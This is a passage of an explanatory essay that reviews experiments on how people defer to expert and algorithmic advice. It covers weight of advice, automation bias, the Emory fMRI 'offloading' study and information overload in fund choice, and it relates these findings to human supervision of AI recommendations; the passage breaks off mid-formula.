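# Expert advice, information overload and deference to AI recommendations: what experimental finance says about human oversight of AI

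## How experiments measure deference to advice

Experimental finance studies financial choices by having people make them in a laboratory or online, usually with real money at stake. The experimenter sets the prices, the odds and the information each participant sees, and can change one thing at a time to measure its effect on the choice. To study advice, the experimenter might ask a participant to choose between a sure payment and a lottery, first without advice and then with an expert's recommendation on the screen.

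The everyday counterpart is an investor with a financial adviser. The investor usually knows less than the adviser, has money to lose, and can accept or reject the recommendation. Someone who supervises an AI system seems to be in a fairly similar position. The supervisor can accept, change or stop what the system recommends or does. Examples are a doctor who reads an automatic warning about a prescription, or a programmer whose AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) requests permission to delete files. The people who deploy such systems often count on the supervisor to catch mistakes.

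Investors and supervisors of AI both work under load. They may have more information than they can use, too little time, or a second task that competes for their attention. An investor may have forty funds to compare by Friday, and a supervisor may be reviewing the two-hundredth request of the day. If load makes investors rely more on their advisers, it might well make supervisors rely more on AI recommendations, and much of the existing research on investors would then help us judge how reliable human oversight of AI is. Whether load affects both groups in the same way is an open question, partly because "relying more" can mean several different things, some of them sensible.

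### The judge-advisor experiment

Deference means moving one's decision towards a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. Most measurements of it come from a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. It has three steps:

1. A participant, the "judge", estimates some quantity without help. It might be the distance between two cities, the year the Suez Canal opened or the future price of a stock.
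2. The judge sees the advice, which is somebody else's estimate of the same quantity, or an algorithm's.
3. The judge gives a final estimate. Keeping the first one is fine, and so is copying the advice or landing anywhere else.

The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

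Suppose a judge first estimates 100, receives advice of 120 and then gives a final estimate of 106. The judge has moved 6 of the 20 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if the judge had ignored the advice and 1 if the judge had copied it.

The example is typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) gives about 30% as the usual figure in the literature. The researchers' own average, pooled from 346 measurements of 17,296 people, was 39%, though they could not rule out that unpublished studies with lower figures would reduce it. Psychologists call the reluctance to move further toward the advice "egocentric discounting". People moved 32% of the way when the experimenter's description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good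 advice. Whether the adviser's real accuracy mattered is less clear, because the researchers could code it for only 35% of the measurements.

Bailey and colleagues found that when an adviser was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. They include stock forecasts in the second group, so the usual 30% figure may understate how far an investor moves, even without information overload.

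Different behaviours can also produce the same average of 0.3. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and copies it the other 30% also averages 0.3, without ever compromising. In their experiment, 89 people made a long series of near-identical judgements about the proportions of two colours and received a machine's recommendation after each, so the researchers could analyse each participant separately. Plain averaging was the most common pattern, but not everyone followed it.

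The largest data set on this point comes from a 2026 conference abstract, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues. They analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies with a model that separates declining the advice, adopting it whole and compromising. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mix varied a great deal between studies and between people, and in some studies declining was more common than compromising. If information load raises the average weight on advice from 0.3 to 0.4, that could therefore mean that everyone moves a little further towards the advice, or that people copy it on one trial in ten where they used to ignore it. These two changes carry different risks when the adviser is occasionally very wrong.

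The measure also has practical problems. When somebody moves away from the advice, researchers typically record a zero, which raises the average slightly. When the first estimate and the advice nearly coincide, the formula divides by almost nothing and can produce extreme values, so researchers drop such cases or cap the results. These choices can change the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. After dropping cases with small gaps and capping the ratios between 0 and 1, it gives a weight of advice of 0.41 for an AI adviser and 0.44 for a human expert. A weight fitted to the forecasts for the same AI adviser is 0.55, with a range of uncertainty (0.36 to 0.70) wide enough to be compatible with 0.41. A reader who found the two figures in separate papers could easily mistake a difference in calculation for a difference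 in trust.

A low weight does not always mean that the advice had no effect. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments on how far the advice lay from the judge's first estimate. People gave less weight to advice that was very near or very far. Near advice often left the estimate unchanged but made the judge more confident in it. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* makes the same criticism more generally, because a best guess is only part of what a person believes, and advice can change how sure the person is without changing the guess. If an AI system made a supervisor more confident in a wrong answer but did not change the answer, the measured weight on its advice would be zero.

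Finally, asking for a first estimate may itself reduce deference. In three studies in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, people estimated the calories in food, and those who held back their own judgement until they had seen other people's opinions were less egocentric and more accurate. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, similarly found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two estimates by others. Real investors and supervisors often see the recommendation before forming any view, so they may give advice more weight than people do in the laboratory.

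### How much deference is sensible

These figures mean little without a standard to compare them with. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive a simple one for estimates that are independent and unbiased, meaning that the judge's errors are unrelated to the adviser's and neither person tends to guess too high or too low.

Call the judge's typical error s_j and the adviser's s_a (both are standard deviations). If the judge puts weight w on the advice and 1 − w on the first estimate, the expected squared error of the mixture is

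(1 − w)² s_j² + w² s_a²

There is no cross term because the errors are independent. The best w makes this as small as possible, so take the derivative with respect to w and set it to zero. That gives w s_a² = (1 − w) s_j², and therefore

w = s_j² / (s_j² + s_a²)

When the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, so psychologists treat a weight of 0.3 as too low in that case. When the judge's typical error is 10 and the adviser's is 5, the best weight is 10² / (10² + 5²) = 100 / 125 = 0.8.

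Now put the judge under load. Suppose that time pressure raises the judge's typical error from 10 to 15 and leaves the adviser's at 5. The best weight becomes 225 / 250 = 0.9. The judge *ought* to defer more, because the judge has got worse. The same formula gives the typical error that results from other weights:

| Weight on the advice | Typical final error, judge's own error 10 | Typical final error, judge's own error 15 |
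|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.3 (the usual figure) | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Best weight (0.8 or 0.9) | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 (copy it) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Weight of advice alone cannot show bias. If someone's weight of advice rises from 0.3 to 0.5 under load, deference has increased sharply, but in this example the typical error falls from 10.6 to 7.9 and the person still defers much too little. Copying the adviser outright would produce a typical error about half a unit larger than the best mixture without load, and about a quarter of a unit larger under load.

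The formula assumes that the judge knows how good both parties are. Bednarik and Schultze found that when the judge misjudges their abilities, weighting by perceived ability still beats a plain average unless the two are close in ability or the misjudgement is large. The formula also assumes that the adviser is unbiased, which is doubtful when the adviser earns commission on some products and not on others. And if the adviser and the judge tend to make similar mistakes, the advice helps less than the formula predicts.

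People fall well short of the standard even under favourable conditions. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers whose skill and confidence the researchers controlled. In the first of two experiments, the advisers were on average about as accurate as the participants, so the sensible weight to give their advice was about 0.5, but the actual weight was 0.36. Even when an adviser was some 20 percentage points more accurate than they were, participants gave its advice a weight below 0.5, and they ended up 12 points less accurate than a model that made the best use of the same information. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and the adviser's before they started, and the errors persisted.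 Participants also gave extra weight to advisers who expressed more confidence, including some who were no more accurate than the participants themselves.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Many recommendations are not numbers. A supervisor asked to approve a deletion, for example, can only accept or reject it. The natural measure for such choices is how often the person follows the system's recommendation, but it is even less informative than the weight of advice.

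Two supervisors can agree with an AI system equally often but differ in how well they catch its mistakes. If the system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a supervisor who accepts all 90 right outputs and rejects all 10 wrong ones agrees with it 90 times. So does a supervisor who accepts all 10 wrong outputs and 80 of the right ones, and rejects the other 10 right ones.

To tell them apart, one has to look at right and wrong advice separately. Over-reliance is following a recommendation that is wrong, and only wrong recommendations can reveal it. An experiment in which the adviser is always right can find plenty of deference and no over-reliance whatever. Under-reliance is rejecting a recommendation that is right. These are the definitions in Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. The review also explains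 why most researchers want to know what the person would have decided alone. If a person and an AI system both give the same wrong answer, a simple count books it as over-reliance, although the person may have been wrong before the advice arrived. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the person's first decision and the advice disagree:

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | What happened |
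|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Twenty of the 22 experiments collected a first decision, which may have reduced deference by committing participants to an answer. Twenty also used lay participants, so their rates of over-reliance may not carry over to professionals who do the task every day.

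### Automation bias

Research on cockpits and hospitals also examines deference to automated systems. In a cockpit, the system alerts the pilot when it detects something, without the pilot first making an estimate, and the danger is that the pilot stops looking. *Automation bias*, an early study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence.

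Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong output (an error of commission) or to miss something because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). The judge-advisor experiment has no equivalent of an omission error, because participants always receive advice.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people missed events when an automated aid stayed silent and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates, half of them with the aid, worked through a simulated flight task with 100 events that called for a response. The aid stayed silent on six events. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and people without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and people followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the experimenter had told them that the aid was fallible and that their gauges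 were always right. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were correct 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%.

The group with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. An aid can be worth having even if it makes people worse at catching its failures, but that depends on how much harm those failures cause, which an average score doesn't measure.

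Studies of omissions especially need a comparison group, because people also miss things without automation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in scenarios that each contained one dangerous error. The students missed the error in 49% of scenarios with no alerts and 8% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the error and instead warned against a safe drug, they missed the error in 78% of scenarios and wrongly left out the safe drug in 64%. The faulty software therefore raised the miss rate by 29 percentage points, but without the no-alert scenarios, the whole 78% would have been attributed to automation. Longer scenarios and interruptions made no significant difference, so more load does not necessarily increase automation bias.

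In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use "automation bias" for over-reliance on an automated system in general, and warn that it can erode a person's ability to control an AI system. It seems more useful to separate the two terms, because over-reliance is an outcome that an experimenter can count, and automation bias is one explanation of it. A person might check all the evidence, find it ambiguous, and side with a system that is nearly always right but happens to be wrong in that case, which would be over-reliance without automation bias. Ambiguous evidence is a weaker explanation for the errors of Skitka's students, who had reliable gauges in front of them.

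### Heuristic and deliberate judgement

The unlucky checker and the person who never looked differ in how they decided. A heuristic is a rule for deciding with little of the available information, such as "do what the expert says". Deliberate judgement means weighing the relevant information oneself. Many psychologists tie this contrast to a theory of two mental systems, a fast automatic one and a slow effortful one. Other psychologists dispute that the mind divides so neatly, but the measurements do not depend on that theory. The contrast is still useful for distinguishing between using a little of the evidence and using a lot of it.

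*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking in two stages. A person first makes a low-effort choice to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise go on to the high-effort stage, in which they decide how far to move toward the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people had given more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people. The preference came from the low-effort stage, where people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's advice outright. Among those who compromised, the weight given to the advice did not differ by source.

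If load takes away people's capacity for effortful work, the model suggests they will compromise less often between the advice and their own judgment. It does not predict whether they will copy the advice or ignore it instead, so load could in principle reduce deference as well as increase it.

The weight a person gives to advice also doesn't show how they reached their decision. Someone who splits the difference by habit gets a weight of 0.5, which looks reasonable but is still the result of a heuristic. A weight of 1 may come from someone who never thought about the question, or from someone who thought hard and concluded that the adviser knew better. To distinguish between these two cases, researchers need some trace of the person's own calculation. One team looked for it in brain scans of people making financial choices while an expert's advice was on the screen.

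## What an expert's recommendation does to a person's own calculation

In *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically “Offloads” Financial Decision-Making under Risk*, Engelmann, Capra and colleagues (2009) at Emory University investigated whether people still work out what their options are worth once an expert has told them which to choose. The team scanned the brains of 24 people, most of them undergraduates, during a long series of choices between a sure payment and a lottery.

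### Choosing with an economist's advice on the screen

The lottery paid either 1,000 units of laboratory money, worth 16 dollars, or nothing. The chance of winning was one of seven values between 1% and 99%, and the sure payment varied from trial to trial. At the end of the session, a dice roll selected one trial, and the participant received what their choice on it had earned.

Before the scan, the researchers estimated the sure payment each participant considered as good as each lottery, and they set the sure payments offered in the scanner around that amount. Someone who valued a lottery at 700 would typically see sure payments between 420 and 820. Many choices were therefore between options the participant valued fairly similarly, and advice can change those choices most easily.

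Half of the 224 trials came with advice, shown as the word ACCEPT above one option and REJECT above the other. In the other half, UNAVAILABLE appeared above both. The adviser was Charles Noussair, an economics professor at Emory and one of the paper's four authors. Participants read about his degrees, his publications and his consulting work for NASA and the Federal Reserve. The experimenters asked them to consider his recommendations but to choose whichever option they found most attractive.

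The advice was to take the sure payment if it was 200 or more, and otherwise to take whichever option paid more on average. For lotteries with a 20% or lower chance of winning, this maximised the average payout. For lotteries with a higher chance, it was extremely cautious. A participant offered a sure 600 or a 99% chance of 1,000, which is worth 990 on average, would see ACCEPT above the 600.

The researchers call the advice suboptimal, and it was, judged by average payout. But following it is not always over-reliance, because a cautious person can reasonably give up some average payout for certainty. Very few people would take 200 for sure over a 99% chance of 1,000, but the way the researchers set the payments would have made such lopsided offers rare.

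### How far the advice moved people's choices

Participants chose what the expert recommended on 72.8% of the trials with advice, and what he would have recommended on 64.1% of the trials without it. So the advice changed, on balance, about 9 choices in 100, or roughly a quarter of those on which people would otherwise have disagreed with him.

Engelmann and colleagues also measured the effect through probability weighting. People who choose between gambles tend to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. If someone thinks a 90% chance of 1,000 is only as good as a sure 800, and each unit of money matters equally to them, they are acting as if the chance were 80%. A curve of these "decision weights" against the true chances looks like a stretched S lying on its side. In the simplest version of the standard formula, the weight on a chance p is

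w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

When α is 1, people weight probabilities at their stated values. The further α falls below 1, the more the curve bends. The estimated α was 0.74 without advice, and advice lowered it by 0.107 (95% interval 0.054 to 0.159). Putting those values into the simple formula shows roughly how large the shift is. The last column shows the weights that the expert's rule implies.

| True chance of winning | Weight without advice | Weight with advice | Weight implied by the expert's rule |
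|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 18% | 10% |
| 80% | 72% | 68% | 20% |
| 90% | 83% | 79% | 20% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 20% |

The researchers also fitted other parameters, so these are not the participants' exact weights. But the shift is clearly small. At a 90% chance, people moved about 4 points towards the expert's rule, which was more than 60 points away.

The expert's rule weights small chances at their stated odds, so in the first row, people who followed him should have moved from 16% down towards 10%. The fitted weight rises instead. The researchers' model let advice change only how sharply the curve bends, and a sharper bend that lowers the weights on large chances automatically raises the weights on small ones. The claim that people moved in the direction of the advice is therefore convincing for large chances, but the rise for small chances may come from the formula.

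A second method, based on the sure payments that participants considered as good as each lottery, gave weaker results. It estimated the shift in α at −0.044, with an interval from −0.119 to 0.030. The researchers describe this result as similar, and the direction is the same, but the interval includes zero, so the estimate is not evidence of a shift by itself.

Response times don't clearly show that advice saves effort. Participants took about 3.5 seconds on average with or without advice. If the advice had spared them the calculation, they would probably have decided faster, although reading and thinking about it may have used up the time saved. When they saw advice, they took 3.2 seconds on average if they followed it and 4.6 seconds if they ignored it. But most of that gap also appeared on trials without advice, where they took 3.2 seconds when they happened to choose what the expert would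 have recommended and 4.1 seconds when they didn't. Most of the gap therefore didn't come from seeing the advice, and probably reflects which choices were easy.

### The offloading hypothesis

The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of how active each part of the brain is. Engelmann and colleagues looked for regions whose activity changed from trial to trial with the size of the sure payment or the weighted value of the lottery. Such regions may be involved in the calculation.

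The study found about a dozen brain areas that tracked the value of either the lottery or the sure payment when participants had no advice. These included parts of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, and the anterior cingulate cortex, deep behind the forehead. With advice, no region tracked the lottery's value. Two small areas still tracked the sure payment, but they became less active as it grew. Meanwhile, the temporoparietal junction and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex became more active. Other studies link both regions to thinking about what other people believe and intend.

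The researchers concluded that one effect of expert advice is to "offload" the calculation of value from the person's own brain. On this account, people assess the adviser instead of working out what the lottery is worth. Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist who popularised the study, went further, writing that the advice largely switched off the processes that financial decisions require and that people's brains were "somewhat dormant". "Dormant" is misleading, because the study found that several regions were more active when the advice was there.

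The milder version also has problems, because it relies on a correlation that was statistically significant without advice but not with it. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* explains why this comparison is invalid. A region that narrowly passes the threshold in one condition and narrowly misses it in the other will seem to have stopped tracking value, even though hardly anything has changed. Showing that advice weakened the tracking requires a direct test of the difference between the two conditions. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, an earlier analysis of 520 neuroscience articles found this mistake in about half of those whose design made it possible.

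Engelmann and colleagues directly compared responses with and without advice, at each chance of winning, in the regions that had tracked value without advice. For the 99% lottery, where the expert's rule was furthest from the average payout, the response was larger without advice in four of the five regions that had tracked the lottery. But they had chosen those regions for their strong results on trials without advice, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls circular analysis, or "double dipping". Regions chosen this way will tend to look weaker on another set of trials, because some of their strong results were partly due to chance.

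Some of the regions that seemed to track value may have been false positives. Engelmann and colleagues tested each voxel (a small cube of brain) at a threshold of 0.001 and did not correct for the number of voxels. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that a typical scan involves over 100,000 such tests, so this threshold could let through up to 100 voxels by chance. The researchers also required more than five voxels together to pass, which removes many false results but probably not all. If a region never tracked value, its failure to do so under advice is not evidence that the advice changed anything.

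Twenty-four people is also a small sample for this purpose. *Small sample sizes reduce the replicability of task-based fMRI studies* (Turner, Paul and colleagues, 2018) compared brain maps from different samples across 11 tasks. According to the summary in *Influence of sample size and analytic approach on stability and interpretation*, samples needed about 40 people, on average, for one sample's map to account for half of the variation in another's. Maps for the gambling task were among the least consistent, with a correlation below 0.6 even at 121 people. A sample of 24 may find a real effect, but a list of regions that appear in one condition and not the other is the sort of detail least likely to replicate.

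Activity in a brain region does not by itself show what a person is thinking. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to another kind of brain imaging, uses the amygdala as an example. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but so do learning, surprise and attention, so an active amygdala does not show that somebody is looking at a fearful face. Similarly, activity in the temporoparietal junction is consistent with participants thinking about the economist's intentions, but it could have other causes. Participants also had good reason to think about him, because they had to work out what sort of advice he gave and his rule was strange.

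Even if the tracking did weaken, the average would not show whether people calculated a little less on every trial or skipped the calculation on some trials and did it properly on the rest. Himmelstein and Budescu's two-stage model would suggest the second pattern. Participants rejected 27% of the recommendations, which at least suggests that they had not handed over the decision altogether.

The researchers say they tried to make the advice as authoritative as possible. That was sensible for detecting an effect, but it makes the size of the effect hard to generalise. Participants at Emory were told to pay attention to advice from an Emory professor, and some may have followed it because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. The study also didn't compare his advice with anyone else's, so the word ACCEPT might have had much the same influence coming from a student.

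### The same advice from an expert and from a student

*Regional Brain Changes Occurring during Disobedience to “Experts” in Financial Decision-Making* (Suen, Brown and colleagues, 2014) compared advice attributed to an expert with advice attributed to a student. Participants had seven seconds to decide whether to buy a stock, given its chances of a gain and a loss. For instance, a stock with a 70% chance of winning 50 dollars and a 30% chance of losing 100 is worth buying, because the average result is a gain of 5 dollars. One group believed the advice came from a financial expert with over 20 years of experience. The other believed it came from the student running the study, who dressed and behaved casually.

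Both groups in fact saw the same scripted advice. It was always right in the first third of the session, right about half the time in the middle, and always wrong in the last third. Participants saw the result whenever they bought, and earned between 45 and 105 dollars, depending on how well they did.

Among the 42 people analysed, those with the "expert" followed 30.4% of the advice and those with the "peer" 27.4%, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference came from the second half of the session, when much or all of the advice was wrong, so the "expert" label seems to have increased over-reliance. This could be reasonable, because each adviser had given 36 correct recommendations in a row by the end of the first third, counting the practice round, and it should take more bad advice to discredit a veteran than a student. But participants did not need to judge the adviser,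 because the screen showed everything they needed to work out the answer.

The agreement rates are hard to explain, which makes them a poor guide to how often people defer to experts, though the two groups can still be compared with each other. About half of the advice was right, so someone who ignored it and calculated perfectly would have agreed with it about half the time, as would someone guessing at random. Actual agreement was well below that, at around 30%.

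Suen and colleagues found more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the superior frontal gyrus when people disobeyed the expert than when they disobeyed the peer. They proposed that people have an "obedience reflex" towards experts and need extra mental effort to override it. This again infers a mental process from activity in a brain region. The anterior cingulate responds to conflicting information, but it also responds to gains and losses of rewards, as *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes, and the task involved winning and losing money. The imaging method is also questionable, because the researchers used a lenient threshold for single voxels and relied on cluster size to weed out false positives. *Cluster failure* (Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues, 2017) discusses a finding by Eklund and colleagues that several common software packages produce too many false positives.

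Some results do fit offloading. In the expert group but not the peer group, several brain regions were more active on trials without advice than on trials with it. The researchers excluded the best example of offloading from the analysis, a participant in the expert group who said afterwards that they had simply followed the advice and never tried to judge the stocks. The remaining participants all said they had mainly used their own strategies.

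*How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making* (Meshi, Biele and colleagues, 2012) used a more sensitive design, varying the adviser's label within each person. In a judge-advisor experiment, 29 people in Berlin estimated the monthly rents of New York apartments from their size, number of rooms and bathrooms, and neighbourhood. Before seeing the advice, they learned whether it would come from an estate agent or from a novice like themselves. All the advice was the true rent, and nobody received feedback, so the two kinds of adviser differed only in their label.

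Participants gave expert advice more weight than novice advice and responded to it faster. No participant gave novice advice more weight on average. Because the advice was always exactly right, giving novice advice less weight was under-reliance, but it was reasonable given what the researchers had told participants.

Meshi and colleagues found that the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when people used expert advice than when they used novice advice, and no region showed the opposite pattern at that stage. This fits poorly with a simple version of offloading, in which expert advice shuts down people's own valuation and should therefore reduce activity in regions linked to value. It doesn't directly refute that version, because the activity may reflect the value of the advice, while Engelmann and colleagues were looking for the value of the options. Meshi and colleagues also left out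 trials on which people did not adjust their answers at all, so the main results describe how people use advice once they have decided to use it.

The evidence that an adviser's label itself influences people looks fairly solid. In *Consider the Source*, Lourenco, Decker and colleagues (2015) gave adolescents and young adults inaccurate advice in a learning task, once from someone their own age and once from an older adult. Both age groups followed the older adult more.

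### Later tests of offloading

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2009 experiment with a much larger sample. The closest study is a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Differential neurobiological effects of expert advice on risky choice* (Engelmann, Moore and colleagues, 2012), which tested the effect of cautious expert advice on early adolescents, late adolescents and adults. In adults, the advice weakened the link between activity in one prefrontal region and the value of the risky option, as offloading would predict. In adolescents, whose choices the advice changed most, it strengthened the link between activity in a different prefrontal region and the value of the safe option, which the expert favoured. So at least in adolescents, the advice seems more likely to have redirected attention than to have stopped the calculation.

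The effect on choices has held up better than the effect on brain activity. In *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, both adolescents and adults took more high-risk gambles when advised to take the risk and fewer when advised to play safe. So the result does not depend on Noussair's particular rule or on a general tendency for advice to make people cautious.

Advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. In *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2016), 24 people looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage. Each received recommendations from a supposed human or machine expert, and 40% of the recommendations were wrong. Both groups were less accurate than ten people who did the task alone. The comparison is loose because those ten took part in a separate study, but it suggests that people let poor advice replace better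 judgements of their own. In the second half of the task, participants accepted the human's bad advice less often than the machine's. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and with 12 people in each group, the difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

In all of these studies, people had a single task and the same time limits with or without expert advice. Suen and colleagues acknowledge that many people would find it difficult to work out the value of a stock in seven seconds, so time pressure may already have contributed to the deference they measured. But none of the studies varied the time limit, so we don't know whether the extra 9 choices in 100 that followed the economist's advice would increase or disappear when people are overloaded.

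Offloading can be tested by giving people a distracting second task. If people with expert advice have largely stopped calculating, the task should worsen their choices much less than those of people without advice. If they are still calculating and using the advice as one more piece of evidence, the task should interfere with that calculation too, and change how closely they follow the expert.

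## How too little, too much and too complex information changes financial choices

The people in the Emory scanner had to consider only a sure payment, a lottery and sometimes a word of advice. Someone choosing a pension fund may have hundreds of products to compare, each with a page of figures. This is usually called information overload, which means more information, or more complex information, than a person can use in the time available. The term covers having too many options, too many facts about each option, or arithmetic that is too hard. Information scarcity is the absence of information that the decision needs, and adding facts to fix it can cause overload.

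Most experiments on these problems leave out the adviser, so they show what people do when they have to cope alone.

### Many options

Employees who make no choice in a retirement plan usually end up in its default fund. Agnew and Szykman (2004), in *Asset Allocation and Information Overload*, suspected that many of them are overwhelmed. In the first of two experiments, 198 people, mostly staff at an American university, could divide an imaginary $1,000 of retirement savings among investment funds or put it all in the default, a low-risk money market fund. Some participants saw 6 funds and others 60, with up to eleven facts about each. Half the menus were one-page tables sorted by type of fund, and half were booklets sorted by company, which made similar funds harder to compare.

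Participants also took a ten-question test of financial knowledge and scored below four on average. Of those who scored below average, 20% put everything into the default, compared with 2% of those who scored above average. The low scorers also reported feeling more overloaded. A shorter menu relieved overload only for the high scorers, and the table format didn't significantly relieve it for either group.

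The second experiment varied how similar the funds were. In the version with the most similar funds, 58 of the 60 were stock index funds with much the same strategy and performance. This time 25% of the low scorers and 4% of the high scorers took the default. This is only partly a replication, because Agnew and Szykman reused the people who had seen the table in the first experiment as their comparison group. But the rates among the 97 new participants, calculated from the published figures, are about 29% and 6%, so the gap remains without the reused group.

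The evidence that shorter menus help only knowledgeable people is weaker. In the first experiment, the supporting difference was significant only at the 10% level. In the second, longer menus increased overload, with no sign that the effect depended on knowledge.

What the low scorers did with longer menus is also hard to square with a simple story about overload:

| Menu | Low scorers, 6 funds | Low scorers, 60 funds | High scorers, 6 funds | High scorers, 60 funds |
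|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct funds, table | 31% | 9% | 0% | 4% |
| Distinct funds, booklet | 25% | 12% | 0% | 4% |
| Similar funds, table | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |

*Share of participants who put everything into the default fund.*

With 60 funds, low scorers took the default more often when the funds were similar, but much less often when the funds were distinct. Only the first result fits the idea that too many options drive people to the default. Each of these groups had only about 20 to 30 people, so a handful of choices could account for some of the pattern.

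Agnew and Szykman suggest that the low scorers may have used some other shortcut. The menu of 60 distinct funds included five money market funds, one of which was the default. The default had no advantage over the other four, but 20 of the 43 people who bought any money market fund bought it, twice as many as bought the next most popular one. The default therefore seems to have attracted people who didn't put everything into it.

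No real money depended on these choices, and there was no right answer. Someone who knows little about funds might reasonably assume that the employer picked a decent default, so taking it is not necessarily a mistake. To count mistakes, researchers need a task in which some choices are clearly worse than others.

### Hard arithmetic and an easy way out

Carvalho and Silverman (2019), in *Complexity and Sophistication*, designed such a task and gave it to 700 members of an American online panel. The task also dealt with another problem in comparing short and long menus. A long menu usually contains different investments, so people may choose differently because they find an option they like better.

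Participants had a sum of money to invest in assets whose payoff depended on a coin toss. In the simple version there were two assets. A share of A might cost 90 cents and pay 2 dollars on tails, while a share of B cost 1 dollar and paid 2 dollars on heads. The complex version added three more assets, each a fixed mixture of A and B, such as 70% A and 30% B. Participants could already create these mixtures by buying A and B, so anyone who noticed this could ignore the added assets, but everyone else had much harder arithmetic to do. Each person faced 25 such problems, and the researchers paid out on one.

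Among participants who had to invest, those with five assets spent almost 20 minutes on their choices, compared with under 11 minutes for those with two. Yet their average expected return was only 11.8%, compared with 19.8% for the two-asset group. They also took less risk, so ordinary caution could in principle explain some of the difference.

Caution can't explain choices that are worse whatever a person's attitude to risk. At the prices above, someone who spends 18 dollars on B gets 18 shares, which pay 36 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Spending the same 18 dollars on A buys 20 shares, which pay 40 dollars on tails and nothing on heads, so the prize is bigger and the odds are the same. People chose a portfolio that was worse in this way 28% of the time with two assets and 37% of the time with five.

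Other participants could avoid each problem by taking a sure payment of 2 to 20 dollars. This was often a bad deal. At the same prices, someone with 26 dollars could buy equal numbers of A and B and receive about 27 dollars however the coin landed, so taking 5 dollars instead would make no financial sense.

One might hope that people who struggle with the arithmetic would use the way out when it helped them. In fact, among people with five assets, having it lowered the average expected payoff by 2.21 dollars, from 26.97. The loss depended heavily on skill, which Carvalho and Silverman measured by numeracy, financial literacy and the consistency of earlier choices. They estimate that the way out cost the least skilled 4.86 dollars per problem and the most skilled about 70 cents, which is close enough to zero that it may be noise. So nobody gained money from it on average. Their estimates of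 how often people made plainly worse choices show what happened:

| With five assets | Least skilled | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|
| No way out: chose a plainly worse portfolio | 60% | 21% |
| Way out: chose a plainly worse portfolio | 30% | 25% |
| Way out: took a payment below what they could get for certain by investing | 38% | 5% |

These are the two ends of a fitted line, so they describe extremes, not typical people. Among the least skilled, the option to opt out halved the number of bad portfolios but replaced them with a larger number of bad payments. The overall rate of plainly worse choices rose by 8 or 9 percentage points at both ends, but mistakes at the lower end were much more expensive.

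Carvalho and Silverman argue that many of these people may have known what they were doing. Working through five assets takes effort, and it probably takes more effort if you are bad at it. Giving up a few dollars to avoid it could be a sensible trade. They estimate the cost of attention, λ, from how strongly people responded to the stakes:

log odds of investing = constant + (1/λ) × log(money to invest / sure payment)

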